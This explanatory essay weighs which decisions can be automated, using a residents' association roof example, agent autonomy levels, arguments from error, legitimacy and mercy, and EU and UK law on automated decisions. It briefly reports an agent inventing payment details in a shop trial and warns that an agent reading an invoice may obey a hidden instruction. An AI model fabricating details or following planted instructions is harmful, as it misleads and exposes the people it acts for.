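# Which Decisions Should Never Be Automated: Voting, Approvals, Contract Signing, Payments and Disputes

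## Five kinds of decision and what it means to automate them

An automated decision is one that software makes and that takes effect without a person considering the particular case. Banks, tax offices and employers have automated decisions for years with fixed rules and scoring formulas. AI agents extend automation to acts that until recently needed a person at the keyboard, such as casting a vote, approving a request, signing a contract, paying a bill and ruling on a dispute. A reserved decision is one that only a person may make, under a law or an organisation's own rules.

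An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying for goods, as well as giving answers. Unlike a plain chatbot, it breaks a goal into tasks, uses outside tools and data, tracks its progress between steps and revises its plan partly on its own (Han, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, 2026). *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) describes agents that book travel and complete online payments. It also describes an earlier trial in which an agent ran a small shop for a month, invented payment details and priced goods below cost. The models have improved quickly, but their performance on ordinary office work remains uneven. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave them jobs its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. The two best models, Claude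 Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A month later, the institute tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### A roof for 120 homes

A hypothetical residents' association of 120 homes needs to replace its shared roof, which will cost $180,000. The members vote on a one-off charge of $1,500 per home. The board approves one roofer's bid, the president signs the contract and the treasurer pays. One owner then receives a fine for paying the charge late and contests the fine.

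All five acts can come down to pressing a button marked "confirm", but they have different effects. A vote expresses a member's will, so there is no correct answer to check it against, and a no vote cast out of dislike for the board is still valid. An approval can be right or wrong, because the board is checking a bid that the property manager has proposed. A signature binds the association, which can usually walk away from the roofer until the president signs but can be held to the terms afterwards. A payment moves money whether or not the association owed it, so a mistaken transfer leaves the account short until somebody recovers the money. The ruling on the fine settles a particular person's rights, even if that person objects.

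### Preparing, making and carrying out

"Automation" covers three things that can happen separately: preparing a decision, making it and carrying it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) drew a similar distinction for human-machine systems. They proposed that designers can automate four functions, each to its own degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. The first two are both preparation. Here is how the division applies to the roof.

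| Decision | Preparing it | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the charge | Explain the roof's condition and the cost per home | Each member chooses yes or no | Count the ballots and bill each home |
| Approval of a bid | Collect bids, check references, compare prices | The board accepts or refuses the proposed bid | Record the approval and tell the bidders |
| Contract | Draft the terms and flag unusual ones | The president commits the association | Apply the signature and send copies |
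| Payment | Match the invoice to the contract and the work | The treasurer decides that the money is due | Send the transfer |
| Disputed fine | Gather the payment records and both accounts | A panel decides whether the fine stands | Cancel the fine or collect it |

Non-specialists seem to make this distinction too. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI before to each judge nine scenarios from a pool of 45. In their own words, many respondents wanted the AI to do a large share of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final say. The scenarios were written descriptions, so what people said they would hand over may differ from what they would do with a working agent.

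The columns can overlap, though, because preparing a decision can settle much of it. If the manager's software collects nine bids and shows the board two, it has made most of the choice before the board meets. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes the human operator's work rather than simply reducing it, and choosing from a machine's shortlist is a different job from reading all nine bids.

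Software that seems only to carry out a decision can also be making one, and disagreement over which it is doing has legal consequences. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Kiril Kalev and Danica Vranjanin, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that the restriction should not cover software that merely executes a choice people have already made. Their example is a website that accepts only credit cards issued in the United States. A machine rejects the European card, but a person set the rule long before. A webmail service that refuses a wrong password is a more extreme case, where applying the restriction would be absurd. They would treat a filter that rejects job applicants with less than three years' experience in the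 same way, if the advertisement stated the requirement. They contrast it with a tool that scores candidates on body language and tone of voice, where the software does the assessing.

The contrast between the card check and the body-language tool is sound, but the job filter is a harder case. According to the same article, Saxony's data protection commissioner treated automated filtering of applicants as automated decision-making even where the employer had set the criteria beforehand. Someone or something still has to determine whether two years of part-time work and an apprenticeship add up to three years' experience, and an applicant whom the filter misreads is rejected without anyone noticing. Under the definition given at the start, the filter and the card check both produce automated decisions, because no person considers the case. Automated decisions differ in how much judgement the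 rule leaves to the software, from almost none to nearly all of it.

### Four levels of authority

Han describes four increasing levels of autonomy for agents in finance: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. For a loan application, an agent that assists retrieves the applicant's credit data, and one that recommends proposes terms. An agent that acts with approval issues the terms once a person has accepted them. An autonomous agent approves the loan, refuses it or sets the price itself.

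The levels on the ladder automate unequal shares of a decision's three parts. Assisting and recommending are both preparation. An agent that acts with approval prepares the decision and carries it out, leaving the person only the approval in between. At this level a person can look most in charge while doing the least, because the software does everything before and after the click.

The same model can be used at every level of authority. Han argues that a lender needs different evidence depending on how much authority it gives the agent. If the agent only summarises the file, a human reviewer still answers for the lending decision, but an agent that can refuse the loan must leave enough evidence for the lender to explain the refusal later. Ability and permission are therefore separate, though writers on agents often confuse the two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy, the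 degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, from capability, its performance on tests, and notes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability tests. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes a five-level scale that measures only what an organisation authorises. It predicts that most real applications will stay in the lowest three levels, where people still supervise the agent.

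OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, released in November 2026, shows the ladder in commercial use. It lets OpenAI's agents pay merchants without seeing the user's card details and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan, as Steele describes in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). This is acting with approval, but OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026).

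Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, thinks that approval is likely to move from the transaction to the instruction, and that it should, because an agent that needs permission for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". Organisations have long worked this way with people. A board that lets its treasurer pay any invoice under $2,000 has approved a rule and will never see most of the invoices.

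*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the arrangement a formal shape, which it calls a delegation envelope. An action lies inside the envelope if it passes four tests: semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional. For a payment to the roofer, those might come to whether this is the payment the board meant, whether an invoice supports it, whether the required steps have happened, and whether the treasurer's office has the power to make it. Inside the envelope the agent acts. At the boundary it must ask, and outside it must pass the matter to someone else or do nothing. Since software often has to infer from ordinary language whether an action passes, a second version works with probabilities. The agent may act only if

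Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as R rises. An agent might need 90% confidence to reorder printer paper, say, and 99.9% to release a $60,000 instalment to the roofer.

An agent working inside such an envelope is at the top level of Han's ladder, even though a person has already made a decision covering a whole class of cases. That top level also includes quite different grants of power, which *Separating Capability from Permission* splits into two levels. At the paper's fourth level, an agent pursues a goal that people have set, within fixed constraints, such as paying this roofer in stages under this contract. At the fifth, the organisation hands over operational authority itself, which is closer to letting the agent run the association's accounts under a general policy.

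### The vocabulary of delegation

Lawyers and economists used the word "agent" for a person who acts on another's behalf long before software could do so, and several of their terms also apply to software. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. In the roofing example, the principal is the association, whether the treasurer or a program sends the money. A mandate is a recorded and usually signed grant of authority that states what an agent may do and within what limits. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns agents that use a person's online accounts, defines such authority as revocable and limited in scope, and keeps the account holder as the contractual principal throughout. Attribution is the legal rule by which a system's action counts as that of a particular person or organisation. If the treasurer's software accepts a change to the roofing contract, attribution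 determines whether the association has accepted it.

A mandate can be clear about money but vague about everything else. Wagman imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The family authorised every payment but still got a trip it had not asked for. Wagman writes that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge" and proposes a mandate that also records priorities, acceptable trade-offs and when the agent must come back and ask.

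When a person stays in the process, the quality of their involvement matters. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose section on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026, classes a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The section does not define meaningful involvement, though ministers may do so by regulation. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, recommends review that is timely, competent and more than a token gesture. A workable definition is review by a person with the authority, information, time and competence to change the outcome. The Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services, under which a process is not "entirely automated" if it gives a person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Under that test, a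 payment process would not count as entirely automated if a treasurer could have stopped the payment but never opened the file, even though no review in the sense defined above took place.

Rubber-stamping is approving whatever a system proposes without judging it. Automation bias is a related psychological tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A treasurer who rubber-stamps approves an invoice without looking at it, while one with automation bias may see that the amount is wrong and still pay because the software marked it correct.

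Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or system controls every step of a transaction. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explained in economic terms why the practice survives. They divided a decision into initiation, ratification, implementation and monitoring, and argued that organisations whose managers do not bear most of the financial consequences separate ratification and monitoring from initiation and implementation. A small firm whose owner bears the losses can let one person handle all four steps. The board has to ratify the roofing bid because the property manager who proposes it is spending $180,000 of other people's money.

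Due process is the fair procedure owed to someone before a decision goes against them: notice, a hearing, an impartial decider and reasons. The owner with the fine is entitled to it, but the roofers who lost the bid generally are not. An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct who or what made a decision, on what authority and with what information.

### What machines do already

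Much of this now runs without people. A direct debit takes money from an account every month on an authority the payer gave once. Scanners count paper ballots. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications filed by 4,487 institutions in the six largest reporting states between 2019 and 2023. Han found that two underwriting systems, both owned by government-sponsored mortgage enterprises, evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of the automated credit decisions in every year. The filings identify the system that evaluated an application but don't show whether a loan officer then considered the result.

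Few people object to a ballot scanner or a direct debit, because a voter marked the ballot and a payer signed the authority. The association could likewise let software collect the bids, count the votes and send the transfers while people still make the choices in the middle column. The question for each of the five acts is therefore which part of the decision to reserve for people.

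## Reasons to keep a decision human when a machine could make it

Some reasons for keeping a decision human weaken as machines improve. These can justify waiting for better machines, but a permanent ban needs a reason that holds even when the machine makes fewer mistakes than the person it would replace. For example, if a residents' association had software that ruled on disputed fines more accurately than a panel of owners, only reasons of the second kind would still support keeping the panel.

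This way of sorting the arguments works only for decisions that have a right answer, such as whether to charge a late fine, which depends on whether the payment arrived by the due date. A machine cannot be more accurate than the voter at choosing a vote, because that choice has no right answer.

### Error

The simplest argument for keeping a decision human is that decisions should go to whoever makes fewer mistakes, and people make fewer than machines. Whether people do make fewer mistakes is an empirical question, and the best-known test of it has been bail. A US judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges' choices with an algorithm's predictions.

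The comparison was difficult because researchers can see whether released defendants commit crimes, but not what the jailed ones would have done. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequity. The researchers addressed these problems in several ways, including one that relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. In one policy simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, and the gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

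Those are best-case figures from a simulation, and no court had handed over its decisions. Later work supports the narrower point that many judges predict badly. Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*

Human decisions can also be very inconsistent. Coglianese (2023), in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, cites a study of the fifteen most active judges in one office of the Social Security Administration, which decides US disability claims. Some granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Unless the judges had very different cases, an applicant's chances depended heavily on which judge decided the claim.

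Preferring people in spite of such evidence can lead to worse results. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to relying on human judgement and found far fewer of them.

A machine can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In 2011 the Houston school district refused to renew more than 200 teachers' contracts because of low scores from a formula based on their students' progress on standardised tests. Ching-Fu Lin, writing in the same book as Coglianese, explains that the teachers could not see how the secret formula worked, and that a court ruled in their favour in 2017. More accurate calculations would not have helped if test scores are a poor measure of teaching. Huq would abandon machine evaluation wherever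 no good measure of job performance exists.

### Bias, manipulation and repeated flaws

Software trained on past decisions can learn the prejudices of the people who made them. Giving the decision back to people to avoid those prejudices returns it to their source. Coglianese points to studies suggesting that certain Black applicants for disability benefits do worse than white applicants before human judges. Correcting a biased model is easier than removing an official's unconscious bias, because engineers can adjust the model mathematically, sometimes with little loss of accuracy.

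High overall accuracy can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time for 90% of the population and 77% of the time for the other 10%. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which is better than an official who is right 90% of the time for everybody, but the smaller group would be better off with the official. The machine therefore has to be more accurate than the official for each group it judges. Even then, as Huq notes, the common measures of false-positive rates cannot all be equal across groups at once. Somebody has to decide which inequality is fairer to accept, because accuracy alone cannot settle that question.

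Outsiders who stand to gain from a decision will also try to influence it. An agent that reads a roofer's invoice may follow an instruction hidden in the document, and a trick that works once may work on every copy of the software. People can be influenced too, for example when a roofer buys the treasurer dinner. Coglianese argues that a machine pursues the objective its designers set, whereas officials may pursue their own interests, so automation leaves less room for corruption if the designers answer to the public. This argument addresses bribery but not deception. Accuracy on honest invoices doesn't predict accuracy on dishonest ones, so a fair comparison with people has to include cases designed to fool the system.

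The fourth worry is that one flaw can recur in thousands of cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices while officials progressively removed human review. According to Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable.

Average accuracy does not capture this risk. Suppose officials and software each have a 1% chance of getting any given case wrong, and each handles 100,000 cases. Both can expect 1,000 mistakes. If the officials err independently, the standard deviation of that number is

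√(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 31.

If the software instead has a 1% chance of a flaw that spoils every case, the standard deviation is

100,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 9,950.

A single software flaw can cause errors in many cases at once. In the extreme, a system would make no mistakes 99 times in a hundred and 100,000 mistakes the other time. Real systems are less extreme, and officials who follow the same bad instruction also make the same mistake. One correction can fix a shared flaw for every future case, while scattered human errors may each have a different cause. Gradual release and regular audits address the risk of shared errors more directly than a reviewer who sees one file at a time and may never notice the pattern.

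### What it costs to wait for a person

Coglianese argues that a machine should be compared with the bureaucracy people actually face. *A Right to a Better Decision*, Coglianese's essay on Huq in The Regulatory Review, points out that some claimants before US agencies wait years for a decision. The disability system alone handles as many as 2.5 million claims a year. Even claimants who eventually win go without the money while they wait.

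Expense also keeps people out. An owner contesting a $75 late fee will not hire a lawyer at $300 an hour, so the realistic alternative to an automated ruling may be no ruling. The same essay describes eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. People who have used it are apparently more likely to return to eBay than people who never had a dispute. The tool may not explain the whole difference, since frequent traders probably have more disputes and return more often anyway. But it does offer a remedy in disputes too small for a court.

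Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, treat human procedures as algorithms too and ask which kind works better. They want officials to decide case by case whether to automate, and to do so only if the task suits machine learning and the change demonstrably improves on current practice. Huq goes further, rejecting a general right to a human decision and proposing instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data, meets common performance standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

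Huq's proposal covers government decisions, such as bail and welfare eligibility, that are made in high volume and have enough past data to support predictions. It leaves out many matters that now go to trial. The case for it is strong within those limits. Even Engin and colleagues, who want certain decisions to stay with people permanently, accept that a government fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve results.

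### Who gave the authority

Legitimacy depends on who makes a decision, not on how good the decision is. A decision binds people because they, or a law they live under, gave a particular person or body the power to make it. If a building's owners elect a board to choose a roofer, a program's choice does not bind them, because they gave that power to the board. If a neighbour with thirty years in roofing signed the contract without asking them, it would not bind them either.

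But bodies that hold authority delegate it all the time. Coglianese thinks machines could even make government more democratic, because software sticks to its goal while thousands of officials may drift from what the legislature wanted. The goal has to be precise enough to write in mathematical terms, which would push lawmakers to say what they mean. However, lawmakers often leave a goal vague because they disagree about it, and Huq observes that public law rarely has a single aim. If the legislature has not decided how to weigh speed against fairness, a programmer will end up deciding.

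When, then, is delegation legitimate? Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for an answer in US administrative law, because Congress already hands power to agencies that know more than it does and may stray from its purposes. Caputo draws five lessons:

- Overseers can balance an agency's freedom to act against the risk that it pursues the wrong ends. Too much interference wastes its expertise, and too little lets it set its own objectives.
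- Delegation should have a specific and limited purpose. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency and be explicit about questions of major importance. Some areas may be best left undelegated. For critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous AI, Caputo would have people make the rules or closely direct the AI that does.
- Procedure can partly make up for an overseer's lack of knowledge. A court that cannot judge the science can still check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave its true reasons, as opposed to plausible ones it thought of afterwards.
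- The people affected should have a chance to comment. They often know things the agency does not, and their participation adds legitimacy.
- Relying on someone else's greater competence is not always a bad idea.

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary. Its third lesson also has a known weakness: as agencies grow more sophisticated, courts and legislators understand them less and fall back on checking procedure. Caputo (2026) calls this the "capability-accountability trap" in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

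In the roof example, these lessons would let the owners authorise software to choose among bids under published criteria, with written reasons and time for comments. A program that took over the choice without permission would not be legitimate. Whoever holds the power to decide can give that permission, unless the power belongs to one person and cannot be transferred.

### Who answers for the result

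Somebody must be able to explain a decision and suffer consequences if it was a bad one, and nobody can meaningfully dismiss or fine software. It follows that a person must answer for the decision, but not that a person must make it, as many people conclude. The person who answers for it could be whoever put the system into use.

Coglianese compares AI to a thermometer. An official who penalises a food company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to explain exactly how it works. An agency could describe its algorithm and the objective it serves, then show that the results are at least as good as those of the old process. The comparison works best when the machine measures something and an official applies the rule. It is weaker when the machine also sets the penalty, because the company may reasonably want to know why it owes $10,000 and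 not $1,000.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) accepts automation in simple, low-stakes matters, such as an online application for a sport fishing licence, provided the applicant can soon appeal to a person nearby. It argues that such cases are relatively rare because most administrative decisions need reasons when they are made.

Language models can now supply reasons for almost anything, which makes the demand for reasons easier to meet on paper. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, Coglianese describes chatbots confidently advising the US government to lower its ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion, and questions whether an agency head could lawfully cite the chatbots. They can assemble such advice from arguments already on the internet, and it may be sensible, but the agency still has to judge the evidence for itself. US courts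 have long held that the agency, not its computer, is responsible for a policy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that US agencies have tried to use language models to undo regulations with barely any human oversight.

### The Non-Delegable Core

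In a July 2026 paper, Engin and colleagues argue that governments cannot legitimately delegate certain decisions to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. This "Non-Delegable Core" contains decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must take part in making these decisions, not just check the output afterwards, and must answer for the result and hold authority that traces back to the people they represent.

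The principle also applies to the combined effect of many decisions. Removing one social media post rarely threatens anyone's fundamental rights, but millions of removals can narrow what the public can discuss. The paper therefore requires an institution that continuously monitors such patterns and has the power to correct them.

They answer three objections. The first is that people wrote the rules, so people made the decisions. The authors reply that the Core consists of decisions that rules cannot settle beforehand. The second is that another AI system could check the first, but they argue that this lengthens the chain of authority without ever reaching a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. They agree that this improves the decision, but say it still leaves no one to answer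 for it.

They argue that better technology makes the problem worse, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it, and human authority becomes nominal. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, is sceptical that the official's presence achieves much.

The weak step in the argument is the inference that because a person must answer for a decision, a person must be present when it is made. By the paper's own account, ministers used to bear responsibility for every decision made under their authority, and no minister was present for all of them. The authors could reply that some official considered each case, and that responsibility in Robodebt became hard to trace once people were no longer involved. Robodebt is good evidence that automation can let everyone escape blame, but a law making one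 named official liable for every notice might also have prevented that.

The boundary also needs to be more precise. Almost any tax demand or parking fine is coercive, and the authors leave it to others to draw the line in fields such as welfare and immigration. Their conclusion exempts decisions that affect no fundamental right, involve no coercion and can be undone. It omits the fourth condition, a hard moral choice, so it is unclear whether that alone would be a reason to keep a decision human.

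Huq also wants people to make ethical and morally charged decisions, but on the technical ground that the machine learning of 2020 was good at prediction and could not weigh values. Language models now write moral arguments on request. Huq's limit could therefore lapse as machines improve, while the Non-Delegable Core would still apply.

### Dignity and mercy

One argument is that someone who may lose their home deserves a decider who can understand what that means, and a machine cannot. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that judging people involves emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated systems rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the decision itself. For example, a panel that has to decide whether an owner is acting in good faith might, if it uses software, end up counting late payments instead.

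Huq doubts that a human decision respects a person's dignity any more than a machine's does. An overworked official may judge an applicant in minutes, take a dislike to them and discuss their failings in public, and a machine would spare the applicant this treatment. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human decider is partly a taste that the next generation may not share. Experiments that measure how fair people find a machine's ruling cannot show whether anyone has a right to a human one.

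Coglianese proposes a right to empathy instead. Under the leading US test of due process, from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the potential to reduce error, and the cost to the government, but not whether the person was listened to. Coglianese would let software decide important cases if it decides them better than people do, and have officials listen, explain and help. Federal employees reportedly spend only about 2% of their time communicating with people outside their agencies, so they could do more of this. But a sympathetic official who can't change the result may only add to the insult, and if the official can change it, a person is making the decision after all.

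Mercy is one reason to keep a decision human. Rules give bad results in cases their writers never imagined, so someone must be able to set the rule aside, and a machine that only applies rules cannot. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake.

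Huq replies that nobody can have a right to mercy, because the decider is by definition free to withhold it. Discretion can also do harm. After the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines non-binding in 2005, differences between judges' sentences almost doubled in some jurisdictions.

Individual appeals can even raise the total number of errors. In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a short essay in Psyche, Huq imagines wealthy parents who successfully challenge low grades that their children deserved. The same could happen with housing. Suppose 1,000 families are refused housing, 50 of them wrongly. Ten of those 50 appeal, and all succeed. Sixty of the correctly refused families also appeal, and 12 succeed. The appeals correct ten errors and add 12, so the total rises from 50 to 52. But this total counts a family wrongly refused housing the same as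 one wrongly given it. Many people would accept wrongly housing 12 families to correct ten wrongful refusals, though this may harm another family further down the waiting list.

Modern AI also weakens the premise that machines only apply rules, since a language model can consider an excuse nobody anticipated. But it may lack the standing to forgive. When the board waives a fine because the owner was in hospital, neighbours are forgiving a neighbour. If software waives the fine, the owner saves the money, but no one has forgiven anything unless the board gave the software that power.

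### Irreversible decisions

Irreversible decisions call for extra care because any decider will sometimes be wrong, but irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer a person. If the machine errs less, insisting on a human decision means more irreversible mistakes. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Coglianese reports that the US Veterans Administration adopted an AI system to identify veterans at higher risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists.

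There is still reason to doubt the accuracy figure itself. Irreversible decisions are often rare, so there may be few past cases to test the machine on, and the next case may be unlike any of them. A delay or an independent second check deals with that doubt, and neither always requires a person.

Engin and colleagues warn that the choice to automate can itself become irreversible. Once a government has built its benefits system around a piece of software, later voters may have no practical way to undo a choice they never made. Greater accuracy does not solve this problem and may make the government more dependent on the software. The remedy is to keep a working alternative and the staff who know how to run it.

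### "Never" or "not yet"

| Reason | Does it survive a more accurate machine? | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Error | No, if the decision has a right answer | Not yet |
| Bias | No, if the machine is better for every group | Not yet |
| Manipulation | No, if the machine also withstands deliberate attacks | Not yet |
| One flaw in many cases | Partly | Not yet at full scale |
| Legitimacy | Yes | Never without permission, and never at all if the power is personal |
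| Answerability | Yes | Never without a named person who answers for the result |
| Dignity | Yes, for people who value a human decider | The option of a person with power to change the result |
| Mercy | Partly | Someone with authority to make exceptions |
| Irreversibility | Partly | Delay, a second check and a way back |

Only legitimacy supports an outright "never", and only for powers that belong to a particular person. Answerability comes close, but a person can often answer for a decision without making it. Voting is the clearest example of a personal power. If software could perfectly predict every owner's vote on the roof, the association could skip the ballot and get the same result, but the owners would not have voted.

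## The legal right to a human decision

The best-known general law on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that are solely automated. It protects individuals, not companies, so it covers little of the roofing example. It would apply to a program that upheld the owner's fine, but not to one that rejected a roofing company's bid.

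Article 22 uses the word "right", but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that the article is a "prohibition in principle". An organisation can therefore break it even if the person affected never objects. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret the article, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

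### What Article 22 prohibits

The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, software alone made it, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals, explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples.

Whether software alone made a decision depends on what the people involved do. Kalev and Vranjanin's article for the IAPP cites a review of cases in which courts and regulators considered the chain of approval, staff training, internal policies, and the quality and timing of the human involvement. How serious a decision's effect is also depends on the circumstances. Refusing someone credit may not change their legal rights, but it can affect them as much as a decision that does, such as cancelling a contract.

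An organisation may still leave a serious decision to software in any of these situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The recitals mention monitoring for fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or religious beliefs, the organisation also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. According to the recitals, automated decisions of this kind should not concern children.

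An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. Such a law must also require sound statistical methods and measures that reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

Under every exception in Article 22, the software may decide first, and a person may look at the case only if someone asks. The article therefore often guarantees only an appeal to a person.

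### When a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only provided information and its clients made the decisions.

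OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse, who took no action against SCHUFA. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Calculating the score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though a different company sent the refusal.

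The Court was also worried about a gap in the law that would let two companies avoid much of Article 22 by dividing the work between them. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of its scoring. The bank might have owed her one but could not have given it, because a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the GDPR's other requirements. The court had serious doubts about the exception because the German statute on scoring regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency calculates it.

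The judgment matters beyond lending because much software officially only prepares decisions. Suppose a housing provider scores applicants from 0 to 100, and its staff reject nearly everyone below 40. An employee signs every letter, but under the Court's reasoning the score could well count as the decision.

The CJEU did not say how often staff must depart from a score, and any fixed rate would be a poor test. A loan officer who studies each file might agree with an accurate score 97% of the time, but so might one who never opens the files. Their agreement rates would be the same, so a court would need evidence of how they worked.

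### The explanation an organisation owes

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, but the agency refused, citing trade secrets.

The information the agency gave CK made little sense. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it showed her indicated very good credit. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also thought the agency should list scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after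 hers, so that she could check its answer.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK, the applicant in the case, how far different data about her would have changed the result. An agency might write, for instance, that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for two years instead of six months.

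This kind of explanation is useful because it gives a person something to dispute. CK could reply that she had in fact lived there for three years. The Court linked the two rights because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand why it went against them.

A short explanation is also harder to verify than a formula. To address this, the CJEU requires a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's data to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret.

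The words "actually applied" will matter more as organisations use language models, which can generate reasons for almost any result. Even a concise and intelligible reason does not explain the procedure behind a refusal if it had no influence on that refusal.

### Looser rules in the UK

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new rules do not apply to decisions made before they came fully into force in February 2026.

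A British organisation can now let software make serious decisions using ordinary personal data without showing that a contract requires it, that a law specifically authorises it or that the person has consented. Automating a serious decision that uses sensitive data still requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Any automated serious decision also needs a lawful reason for using the data, and that reason cannot be "recognised legitimate interests", a set of approved public-interest purposes for which the organisation doesn't have to weigh the effect on the people concerned.

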